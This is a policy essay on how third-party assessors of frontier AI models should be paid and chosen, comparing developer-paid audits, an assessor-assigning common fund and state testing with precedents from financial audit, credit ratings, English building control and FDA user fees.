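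Researchers have found that inspection improves audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could inspect some of these auditors but not others, because some foreign governments had refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors it could inspect gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no such difference between the two groups before inspections became possible.

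*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, compares companies whose auditors came under inspection at different times. Once a company's auditor was subject to inspection, the company's share price responded more strongly to surprises in its reported earnings, which suggests that inspections also led investors to trust the figures more.

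*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, 2017) found that auditors who had been criticised more often by inspectors went on to issue more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls. The increase came among clients whose accounts contained misstatements, so the auditors had become more accurate rather than harsher with everyone.

The evidence for the ban on consulting is weaker. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam studied financially distressed companies just before Sarbanes-Oxley. Auditors that earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail, and the size of the audit fee made no difference either. The paper attributes this to auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation. This is good evidence for client payment,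 but an auditor's failure to warn of a bankruptcy soon becomes visible. An AI assessor's leniency could stay hidden for much longer.

Inspection has not made audits reliably good. The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, also cheated on its inspections. It obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and revised its working papers before the inspectors came. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

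More importantly for AI, clients paid all the auditors compared in these inspection studies. The studies support adding an inspector when clients pay auditors, but they don't show whether auditors would do better if someone else paid or chose them.

The state AI laws have so far copied the cheaper parts of this system:

| Safeguard | Audit of listed US companies | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 |
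|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | Independent directors | The developer | The developer, if it wants one |
| Fee tied to the result | Banned | Banned | Banned for IVOs |
| Selling other services to the client | Many services banned | Unclear | No interest likely to impair independence |
| Inspection of the auditor's files | Regular, by the PCAOB | None in the audit clause | No regular inspection in SB 813; the state may investigate alleged violations under AB 1405 |

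A PCAOB for AI would also have less to inspect. Financial auditors work from ledgers that companies routinely keep, while a developer may have no comparable record of why it judged a model safe. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

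### The client can still leave

A licensed assessor may still lose a client by writing a strict report. Before Enron, companies used their power to change financial auditors to get more favourable opinions. Lennox, in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), estimated what opinion each of a large set of British companies would have received if it had made the opposite decision about changing auditors. The companies' actual decisions lowered their chances of an unfavourable opinion.

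In *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (2016), Nathan Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to American companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley reform. They found signs that companies still shopped successfully for clean opinions on their financial controls, especially where audit firms competed more. This is a problem for the IVO model, which relies on competition to improve assessors' methods.

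Defenders reply that under a good licensing system, inspectors hold every assessor to the same standard, so a developer that leaves a strict assessor will find the next one just as strict. The system can still deter switching if some differences remain, because a new team would need time to learn the developer's systems and the developer would have to trust more outsiders with its secrets.

The law could also require developers to explain why they change auditors, at almost no cost. A listed American company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements over its accounts. The departing auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's version. Neither the Illinois audit clause nor SB 813 has a similar rule, so an Illinois developer could interview several auditors, hire the most accommodating one and replace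 it the next year without explaining why.

The threat of revocation is harder to make credible. Andersen's collapse left four firms to audit most of the world's large companies. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, American prosecutors settled for $456 million and conditions on its conduct instead of seeking an indictment that might have destroyed the firm. A licensing body with only two or three capable IVOs would face the same difficulty, especially if developers could not legally operate without an assessment. It would need penalties less severe than revocation, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients.

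### Auditing without an agreed standard

NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, reasonably objects that no agreed standard exists for auditing AI. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accountancy, where it refers to an established body of rules, but frontier AI safety has no such rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

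Illinois partly avoids the problem by having auditors check whether developers comply with the law, mainly whether they have written and followed a safety framework. An auditor can do that without a general theory of AI safety, but the developer writes the framework and so largely decides what it is audited against. In a September letter that ARI (2026) published, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards instead. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

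The history of accounting suggests that audits can begin before a standard is finished. Congress began requiring independent audits of companies that sell shares to the public in 1933 and 1934, but American accountants did not adopt a general set of auditing standards until 1948. Between those dates, auditors were found to have approved the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose books included large stocks of goods that did not exist. After that scandal, the profession made it normal practice for auditors to inspect stock in person. Mandatory audits gave accountants the experience, including embarrassing failures, on which they based their rules. AI assessors could learn in the same way, but their early failures might do far more harm.

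Fathom responds that a law should set the goal and let competing IVOs develop the methods. But this gives clients the most choice when assessors' methods differ most. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model of credit ratings, clients gain most from shopping around when honest assessors disagree. NetChoice's objection is therefore a better argument against letting developers choose their assessors than against requiring audits. Until methods converge, a developer can pick the method that suits its model, and no licensing body will have firm grounds for calling the result wrong.

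## The case for a common fund that assigns assessors

A developer can pay for an assessment without choosing who carries it out. Under a common fund, all the developers pay in, and an administrator hires the assessors and assigns them to models. A developer that receives a harsh report can't switch to another assessor, because the administrator also makes the next assignment. Developers also can't look for the assessor whose method suits their model. In the opening example of three honest assessors, choosing one at random would cut the chance that a model that should fail passes from 40% to 16%.

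The industry would still pay for the fund, which is fair because developers create the risks that assessors look for. A levy would also be easier on small companies, since each company would pay in proportion to its spending, whatever its assessment costs. Desai warns that smaller developers will stay out of an assessment system they can't afford. Brundage and colleagues call it urgent to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

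### Two designs

In a plan that the Federation of American Scientists published in September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse with federal oversight of auditing firms. The clearinghouse would set minimum standards and accredit the firms that meet them. Developers that opt in would pay fees, which would support the auditors and help new firms enter the market. The clearinghouse would assign each audit to an accredited firm to prevent conflicts of interest.

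Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to testing by a federal agency because they think the Supreme Court has weakened the agencies. They cite *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. They expect more partisan influence on agencies as a result, and want Congress to make sure agencies can still oversee private auditors. But partisan officials who oversee the clearinghouse could also pressure it over which auditors it chooses.

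Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Their model is the German inspection association TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The AI version would work as follows:

1. The Frontier Model Forum brings the founding companies together and provides the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.
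2. Each company contributes a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%. Philanthropists can add to this.
3. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
4. The non-profit decides who qualifies as an assessor, based on such things as experience in attacking models to find their weaknesses and good internal security. It also approves evaluation methods and updates them.
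5. The fund selects and pays the assessors, and replaces a company's assessor after a set period.
6. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

Koivula and Tlaie estimated that a levy of 0.05% of capital spending would cost a leading company between $10 million and $50 million, since such companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. Large American companies pay audit fees in the same range. However, a developer that rents its computing from a cloud provider may report little capital spending of its own, so a levy on total computing costs would be fairer.

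Both plans let developers choose whether to join, which is their weakest point. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out and hire its own assessor, or none. In 2013, the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* raised similar questions about bond ratings, including whether assignment should be mandatory and what would happen if rating agencies declined to take part. State laws could close this gap for AI by accepting only assigned audits. Illinois would need to change only the clause of its audit law that lets the developer choose its auditor.

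### What the lot changes and what back-checks change

Suppose four developers each need three assessments a year, and a fund pays a flat $2 million for each of the twelve. Six assessors qualify. For any one developer, two of the six have a conflict of interest, such as a recent consulting contract, so the administrator picks an assessor at random from the other four. The administrator also picks one assessment in five at random for a back-check. On average, an assessor does two assessments a year and earns $4 million.

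If a back-check costs as much as the original assessment, the fund spends $28.8 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie's levy would raise $38 million from four developers with $19 billion each in capital spending, leaving about $9 million for administration.

In the opening section's example, the client chooses its assessor. Being strict costs the assessor $2 million on average (a 25% chance of losing an $8 million client), while being lenient costs $1 million on average (a 5% chance of a $20 million loss).

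When a common fund assigns assessors, being strict no longer costs an assessor money, because the developer can't drop it. Being lenient still costs $1 million on average, so the assessor is better off financially being strict. This would hold even if the developer kept some influence over the assessor, for example by complaining to the administrator or offering other work, as long as the chance of losing the $8 million by being strict stayed below 12.5%.

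However, assigning assessors by lot gives them no reason to work hard. Suppose a thorough assessment costs the assessor $1.7 million in staff time and a cursory one costs $500,000. The fee is the same, so the cursory assessment saves $1.2 million. If it carries the same 5% chance of exposure as leniency, the expected loss from exposure is only $1 million, which leaves the assessor $200,000 better off. Random assignment alone could therefore reduce leniency but lead to cursory assessments instead.

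Back-checks deal with both problems if they are accurate. A lenient report then goes undetected only if no back-check covers it (an 80% chance) and nothing else exposes it (a 95% chance). The chance of exposure rises from 5% to 24%, and the average cost of leniency rises from $1 million to $4.8 million. This higher cost is enough to deter leniency even if developers keep choosing their assessors.

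Real back-checks will sometimes be wrong. The table gives the assessor's average costs in millions of dollars, on the assumption that a wrongful finding of leniency costs the assessor as much as a correct one.

| Arrangement | Cost of a strict report | Cost of a lenient report | Better for the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, no back-checks | 2.0 | 1.0 | Lenient, by 1.0 |
| Assignment alone | 0 | 1.0 | Strict, by 1.0 |
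| Accurate back-checks alone | 2.0 | 4.8 | Strict, by 2.8 |
| Back-checks alone, catching a quarter of lenient reports | 2.0 | 1.95 | Lenient, by 0.05 |
| Back-checks alone, catching half of lenient reports and condemning a quarter of honest ones | 3.0 | 2.9 | Lenient, by 0.1 |
| Assignment with the same inaccurate back-checks | 1.0 | 2.9 | Strict, by 1.9 |
| Assignment with accurate back-checks | 0 | 4.8 | Strict, by 4.8 |

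When the client chooses the assessor, back-checks stop working once they catch fewer than about 26% of lenient reports. False alarms add to the problem by penalizing honest assessors. If back-checks condemn a quarter of the honest reports they examine, an honest assessor has a 5% chance of losing $20 million on each job. That average loss of $1 million per job, half the fee, might well drive good assessors out of the field.

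The administrator could require a second back-check to confirm the first before it penalises anyone. If the two checks make independent errors, wrongful findings fall from one in four to one in sixteen, but the share of lenient reports caught also falls, from a half to a quarter. Leniency then earns an assessor $300,000 more than strictness if clients choose their assessors, whereas strictness earns $1.7 million more if the fund assigns them. The best argument for combining assignment with back-checks, as economists did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, is that assignment makes the fund less dependent on accurate back-checks. That could matter a great deal in AI evaluation, where experts can honestly disagree about a result.

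The fund would also have to penalise assessors for overstating risks. If it penalised them only for being too lenient, they could protect themselves by exaggerating every danger, and they would not lose clients by doing so because the fund assigns their work.

### The Franken amendment

American bond rating came close to such a system. Rating agencies used to charge investors, but according to Brookings, a Washington think tank, photocopiers helped end that in the 1970s by making it easy for investors to share ratings with others who hadn't paid. Agencies began charging issuers instead. Charging investors again would bring back the free riders, so there is a good case for having issuers keep paying but no longer letting them choose the agency.

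Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed this for credit ratings after the financial crisis. Credit rating agencies had given top grades to most mortgage securities, and later downgraded 90% of those they had rated in 2006 and 2007 to below investment grade, according to *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* (Dyess, 2015). In May 2010 the Senate passed the Franken amendment as part of the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. The amendment applied to structured finance products, which are securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages.

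The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, reprinted the Senate's text in its *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). Under that text, the SEC would have set up a Credit Rating Agency Board with a majority of investors' representatives. An issuer seeking a first rating would have had to apply to the board rather than approach an agency itself. The board would have picked a qualified agency by a published method, such as a lottery or rotation, and would have been barred from asking for or considering the issuer's preference.

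The amendment went further than a plain lottery by letting the board give good agencies more work and poor ones less. The board would evaluate every agency at least once a year, looking at how the securities it rated had performed and how its ratings compared with those of other agencies. An agency could refuse an assignment, but it had to explain why in writing, and the SEC would publish the explanation. Agencies could set their own fees unless the board decided to regulate them.

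Issuers could still buy further ratings once they had the assigned one. They would have to tell the public which was which.

The amendment had wide support in the Senate but did not survive the final negotiations on the bill. Dyess attributes this to an outcry from the rating industry. A commentary from the think tank CEPR blames Barney Frank, who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, for having it turned into a study. The final act still kept the Senate's system as a strong default. After the study, the SEC was to adopt that system if it found a rule necessary or appropriate, unless it decided an alternative would serve investors better.

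SEC staff published the study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, it weighed three options: assignment, changes to an existing programme meant to encourage ratings that no issuer had requested, and other ways of paying agencies. The staff chose none of them and recommended a roundtable instead. They doubted that assignment would do much about the conflict of interest, since issuers could still shop for additional ratings, and they feared that some agencies would not take part. Even if most agencies did, the market might not change much, because the three largest accounted for about 94% of outstanding structured finance ratings.

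The worry about additional ratings is valid but easy to overstate, because under the amendment investors would always have had one rating from an agency the issuer had not chosen. They could have compared the additional ratings with it and treated a large gap as a warning.

At the roundtable in May 2013, Douglas Peterson, the president of Standard & Poor's, said that assignment could create new conflicts and would be costly and slow to introduce (Carrier Management, 2013). His firm had a great deal to lose from it. Scott Garrett, a Republican congressman, objected more persuasively that investors would treat an assigned rating as tacitly endorsed by the government and rely on it too much. The Senate's text required a disclaimer on every assigned rating, but readers may ignore disclaimers. An AI certificate from a federal clearinghouse would carry the same risk.

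The SEC never adopted an assignment system. An advisory committee looked at the idea again in 2019 and 2020 and declined to recommend it, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations (NRSROs) Play Vital Role in Capital Markets* (2021). The provision was still in the US Code in April 2026, as PolicyRisk's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* shows. So assignment of bond ratings has no record of success or failure. Its history mainly shows that a proposal can stall when Congress leaves the final decision to a regulator and the assessors oppose it. AI reformers might do better to require assignment by statute while most assessors are still small and have little business to protect.

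### Builders and their inspectors in England

England has gone further, though so far only for its most dangerous buildings. The Building Act 1984 let builders choose whether a local authority or a private inspector checked that their work met the regulations. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The public inquiry found that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, and that competition had created a similar conflict for the local authorities.

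Local authorities are public bodies with a legal duty to enforce the rules, yet they too came under pressure to please builders once builders could go elsewhere. A fund that uses public bodies as assessors may therefore not remove this pressure if the assessed party still chooses among them.

The Building Safety Act 2022 ended the choice of who handles building control for higher-risk buildings in England, mainly tall blocks of flats. A national regulator now does it. People building anything else can still choose from nearly 250 local authorities and around 80 private firms.

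The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up on the inquiry's recommendation, wants to stop builders choosing their inspector for other buildings too. It heard that some private inspectors put off formal action to protect their commercial relationships, and that pressure from clients, rather than risk, could determine how often inspectors visited a site. Under its plan, new public bodies would allocate the work according to competence, capacity and risk. During a transition, builders could name a preferred inspector, but the public body would decide. The panel would prefer that these bodies did not also sell inspections, because they might then allocate work to themselves.

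Ministers have not adopted this plan. The UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026) accepts the panel's overall diagnosis and promises further analysis, with consultation where required. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the government is also considering how building control should fit with a planned single regulator for construction. The panel advises starting slowly, citing the difficulty of setting up the regulator for higher-risk buildings and a shortage of inspectors. The shortage of assessors would be even worse in AI.

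### Running a fund with six assessors

A plain lottery could send a team of cybersecurity specialists to judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The administrator can avoid this by keeping a separate list for each kind of risk, much as the English panel would allocate inspectors by competence. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with endorsements for particular specialties, and suggest that assessors form consortia when no single one has all the skills. But separate lists shrink an already small pool. If only three of the six assessors understand biology and two of those have a conflict, only one is eligible and a lottery is unnecessary. In that case the administrator should appoint the remaining assessor and publish its reasons. The developer still has no say in the choice, which is the main purpose of assignment.

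Rewarding quality is harder, because the administrator would need to know which assessors are better. The Franken amendment would have given better rating agencies more work, and an AI fund could do the same by weighting the lottery. If one of four eligible assessors held two tickets and the others one each, its chance of getting the job would rise from 25% to 40%. Rating agencies produce thousands of ratings, and defaults eventually show which were wrong. But in the worked example, each assessor does two assessments a year and one in five gets a back-check, so the administrator would get evidence about a given assessor only once every two and a half years on average. Weights based on so little evidence would mostly reward luck.

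Back-checking every assessment would cost another $24 million a year at full price, more than the levy could cover at its lowest estimate. A cheaper method is to give all six assessors the same test model with a planted fault and see who finds it. These tests would also give the fund a reason to pay for training and let new firms prove themselves before they take on real work.

The small pool also means that assessors and developers will get to know each other, and an assessor may hope for a job with a developer. With four names in the draw and three assessments of a developer each year, each assessor has a 58% chance of being assigned to that developer at least once in a year. Strict rotation can't solve this, because if three different assessors examined a developer's models in one year and had to sit out the next, only one would remain. Koivula and Tlaie's rotation after a longer set period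 is more practical, and it spares developers from explaining their systems to a new team every few months.

A developer could also exploit the rule on conflicts by giving small consulting contracts to the two strictest assessors to get them excluded from the draw. Accredited assessors should therefore take no other work from any developer in the scheme. They would lose income as a result, and the flat fee might have to rise to compensate.

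Antitrust law is a serious obstacle for a voluntary fund. If four competitors agree to pay each assessor $2 million, they risk a charge of fixing prices as buyers, and an assessor that failed to qualify could accuse them of a boycott. Koivula and Tlaie think an independent non-profit would ease these concerns. It would help if the non-profit set the fees and chose the assessors on its own, but the companies would still have agreed to buy through it. A law that imposed the levy and gave the administrator its powers would be much safer, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than making a deal with one another.

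Developers could try to control the fund itself. The Structured Finance Association objects to assigned ratings on similar grounds, arguing that a board would replace one conflict of interest with another. The danger is real, since a captured administrator could weaken every assessment at once, not just those of a single assessor. Dyess accepts that a board would bring new conflicts but finds them preferable to the existing one between issuer and agency. An AI fund could copy some useful protections from the Franken amendment, which gave investors the majority on its board and required board members and staff who discussed a job with an agency, issuer or investor to disclose it at once and withdraw from matters involving that organisation. The fund could give the majority to those who rely on assessments, such as hospitals and insurers, and hold its lotteries in public.

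Money would be a more direct means of control. If one developer had $100 billion in capital spending and the other three had $19 billion each, a 0.05% levy would raise $78.5 million, and the largest developer would pay nearly two-thirds of it. In an opt-in fund, that developer could threaten to leave after a harsh report, which would give the administrator the same reason to please it that an assessor has to please a client. With a compulsory levy at a rate fixed in law, the developer could still complain and lobby, but it could not withhold its contribution.

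## The case for assessors who take no money from developers

Even a fund that assigns assessors may get most of its money from one or two developers. The alternative is to take no money from developers. Donors can pay non-profit assessors, or the state can test models at taxpayers' expense. Neither loses income when it reports bad news. In the earlier inequality, *V* (the client's value to the assessor) falls to zero, so leniency is never profitable, however small the chance of exposure.

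### What donors make possible

Since 1936, the American magazine *Consumer Reports* has relied on readers and donors for its funding, carried no advertising, and bought the products it tests from ordinary shops. In 1988 it rated a Suzuki car "not acceptable" because the car tipped up in its tests. Suzuki could not threaten to withdraw advertising, but it sued in 1996, and the case was not settled until 2004. A small non-profit might not survive eight years of legal bills, so an assessor that refuses developers' money still needs reserves or legal protection.

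Donors also pay for research that developers have little reason to commission. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising directions. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools with 16 experienced programmers, who believed the tools had made them about 20% faster but took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved a great deal since, but a firm that depended on fees from the companies that sell them would have had a good reason not to run the trial.

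### Donors with shares in AI companies

Several of the main donors have invested in Anthropic. The company's 2021 announcement of its first big funding round lists Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt as investors, along with SaferAI's funder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz is the main source of money for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR. Anthropic's September 2025 list of investors includes Jane Street, a trading firm where some staff give to METR.

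*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also points out that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. The essay found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant. It inconsistently gives $336 million as both Coefficient's spending on AI safety since 2017 and its spending on all causes since 2011. The all-causes total can't be right if, as the essay also reports, Coefficient expected to give away about $1 billion in 2026 alone.

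A client wants a good report on itself, but a donor who owns shares in Anthropic gains both from a lenient report on Anthropic and from a harsh one on OpenAI. The donor's influence would therefore do the most damage to comparisons between companies. An assessor that publishes such comparisons should list its donors' shareholdings beside them.

An assessor with few donors depends heavily on each one. Suppose a donor provides $10 million a year and the assessor expects the grant to last three years. In the earlier example, leniency costs an assessor $1 million on average. A 3.3% chance of losing this $30 million donor over a strict report has about the same expected cost. Most donors have no reason to punish a strict report, so the real chance may be far lower. But an assessor with one dominant donor could lose most of its funding if it misjudges that chance.

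Donors also disappear for reasons unrelated to the assessor's work. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become large donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began as the evaluations team, said it would return a $1.25 million FTX grant because it thought the money belonged to the exchange's customers.

Assessors who refuse developers' money may soon have to turn down more of it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* projects could come to $37.8 billion. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees also covers gifts made "at the direction of" an employee, such as a founder's gift through an intermediary. It's less clear what METR should do about a foundation that mixes founders' money with other people's. If much of the new money for AI safety comes from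 Anthropic shares, assessors with strict rules will have to compete for staff against assessors who can accept it.

### The state as assessor

A government can compel a developer to cooperate, which no donor can. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that unless companies are required to disclose, officials can't be confident what capabilities a company is creating before it deploys them. MIRI wants government evaluators to have access to systems still in development. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of weapons that they could not share with most private firms, and they can report urgent findings to someone with the power to act on them.

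The SAFE AI Act is the fullest American version of this idea. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would require models to meet government safety standards and let the commerce secretary block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities.

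*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but gives no budget. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of the rest would take 18 months, by which time the evaluators would face very different models.

Stationing officials inside a company has precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating American nuclear power station. It reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff.

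Recruiting enough competent officials would be harder. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, far less than frontier developers pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends special hiring powers, competitive pay and sustained funding for an enlarged CAISI. In a June explanation of an earlier bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) cites the difficulty of recruiting as a reason to prefer private assessors, which it calls "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

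Governments can also pay for outside expertise. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes writing a test from running it. Officials could write the tests themselves, work with contractors or give grants to outside groups. Grants would spare non-profits from relying on a few rich donors, but the non-profits would then rely on a government.

### An unpublished testing framework

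The United States has begun to test models under rules that the public can't read. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government their models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials went through a draft with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

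There may be good reasons to keep some of the framework secret, since a detailed test for bioweapons skills could help someone build a bioweapon. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know which models qualify for review or what happens to a model that fails. ARI (2026) and 27 other groups made this point in a letter to President Trump in September. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They also warned that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage smaller developers.

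The government has more power over the process than the word "voluntary" suggests. In June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, then allowed them back after working with the company on security. The models may have been too dangerous to sell, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the government would have treated a more favoured company the same way.

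Political pressure is therefore a serious objection to state testing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked officials at CAISI, now also called CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. A president may want American models released quickly to stay ahead of China, or to punish a company that criticises the administration. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a federal review staffed by intelligence officials and influenced by large technology companies would be no better than leaving the decision to company executives.

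Publication can expose political interference, though it can't prevent it. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which wanted to let girls under 17 buy a morning-after pill without a prescription. The FDA's commissioner publicly disagreed and cited the agency's scientific review. In 2013 a federal judge used that record to reverse the decision, which he called politically motivated. The public might never find out if the White House overruled CAISI's testers today.

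### Drug companies and their regulator

The FDA's drug reviews are a middle case, in which a public agency does the work and the companies it regulates pay for much of it. In the late 1980s, the FDA typically took more than two years to review a new drug, and both AIDS patients and drug companies wanted it to move faster. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act.

A company pays the FDA a fee when it applies to sell a new drug, about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 if the application includes clinical data. It also pays about $442,000 a year for each approved product. It owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, it can't choose its reviewers, and no rival agency can approve the drug instead. The FDA can collect fees only if Congress keeps the agency's tax funding above a minimum, which stops the fees from replacing public money.

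In return, the FDA aims to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and 90% of priority applications within six months. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its goals with the industry. Fees now cover roughly two-thirds of its human drug programme, so it would have to dismiss many reviewers if the law lapsed.

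A single drug company therefore has little financial hold over the FDA, but the industry as a whole has a good deal, which it has used mainly to make reviews faster. The fees also affected what the agency worked on, because until 2002 it could spend them only on reviewing new drugs, not on monitoring drugs already on sale for harm.

Reviews did become much faster. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, attributes the faster reviews to extra staff and finds that it mattered little whether fees or taxes paid for that staff. Congress could presumably have bought the same speed with tax money.

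The evidence on safety is mixed. The Government Accountability Office found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after. In *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (2014), Cassie Frank and colleagues followed drugs for up to 16 years and counted 26.7 withdrawals or new serious warnings per 100 drugs approved after the law, compared with 21.2 before it. But regulators may have become quicker to issue warnings. American patients had also begun to get many drugs before Europeans did, so fewer problems had already been found abroad.

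In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals bunched up just before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, ranging from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff challenged the data and found no significant difference in their own analysis. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by the conclusion. In a fuller 2012 paper, the team again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

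In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had nearly twice the rate of later safety problems, while those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. The deadline result is hard to explain by difficult drugs taking longer to review, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer. So a quick review is not necessarily careless, and the problem seems to come from having to decide a hard case by a fixed date.

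The faster reviews probably did more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), estimate that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper estimate of the loss from unsafe drugs is about 56,000 years. Earlier access to an AI model might also do good, but a dangerous model could harm many people who never chose to use it.

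None of these studies isolates the effect of the fees, because fees and deadlines were introduced together. They support charging developers for public testing, provided that developers don't also negotiate the timetable. The White House framework charges no fee but allows at most 30 days before release, so testers could face the same pressure as the FDA's reviewers. A better rule would let testers extend the review when they find something worrying.

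Fees are more dangerous when companies can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the American savings banks it supervised, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it from another regulator. A Senate inquiry found that one bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12–15% of the office's revenue and that the office's supervision of it was feeble. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. The FDA collects fees from hundreds of companies, but an AI regulator with six equal payers would get 17% of its fees from each, a larger share than the office got from Washington Mutual. The law would therefore have to make the fees compulsory and rule out any alternative regulator.

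### What each could pay for

If six companies fall under the Illinois audit law and an audit costs $5 million, the annual bill is $30 million.

| Source of money | Amount a year | Audits at $5 million each |
|---|---|---|
| METR's $17 million grant from the Audacious Project in 2024, if spread over three years | $5.7 million | 1 |
| US AI Safety Institute's maximum budget in 2024 | $10 million | 2 |
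| CAISI's budget under a June 2026 draft bill | $100 million | 20 |
| Levy of 0.05% on the capital spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026 (over $600 billion) | Over $300 million | Over 60 |

The figure for CAISI comes from the think tank LawAI and is the amount the bill would authorise, though Congress often appropriates less. The levy would raise far more than the $38 million in the earlier example, which was based on capital spending of only $19 billion per developer.

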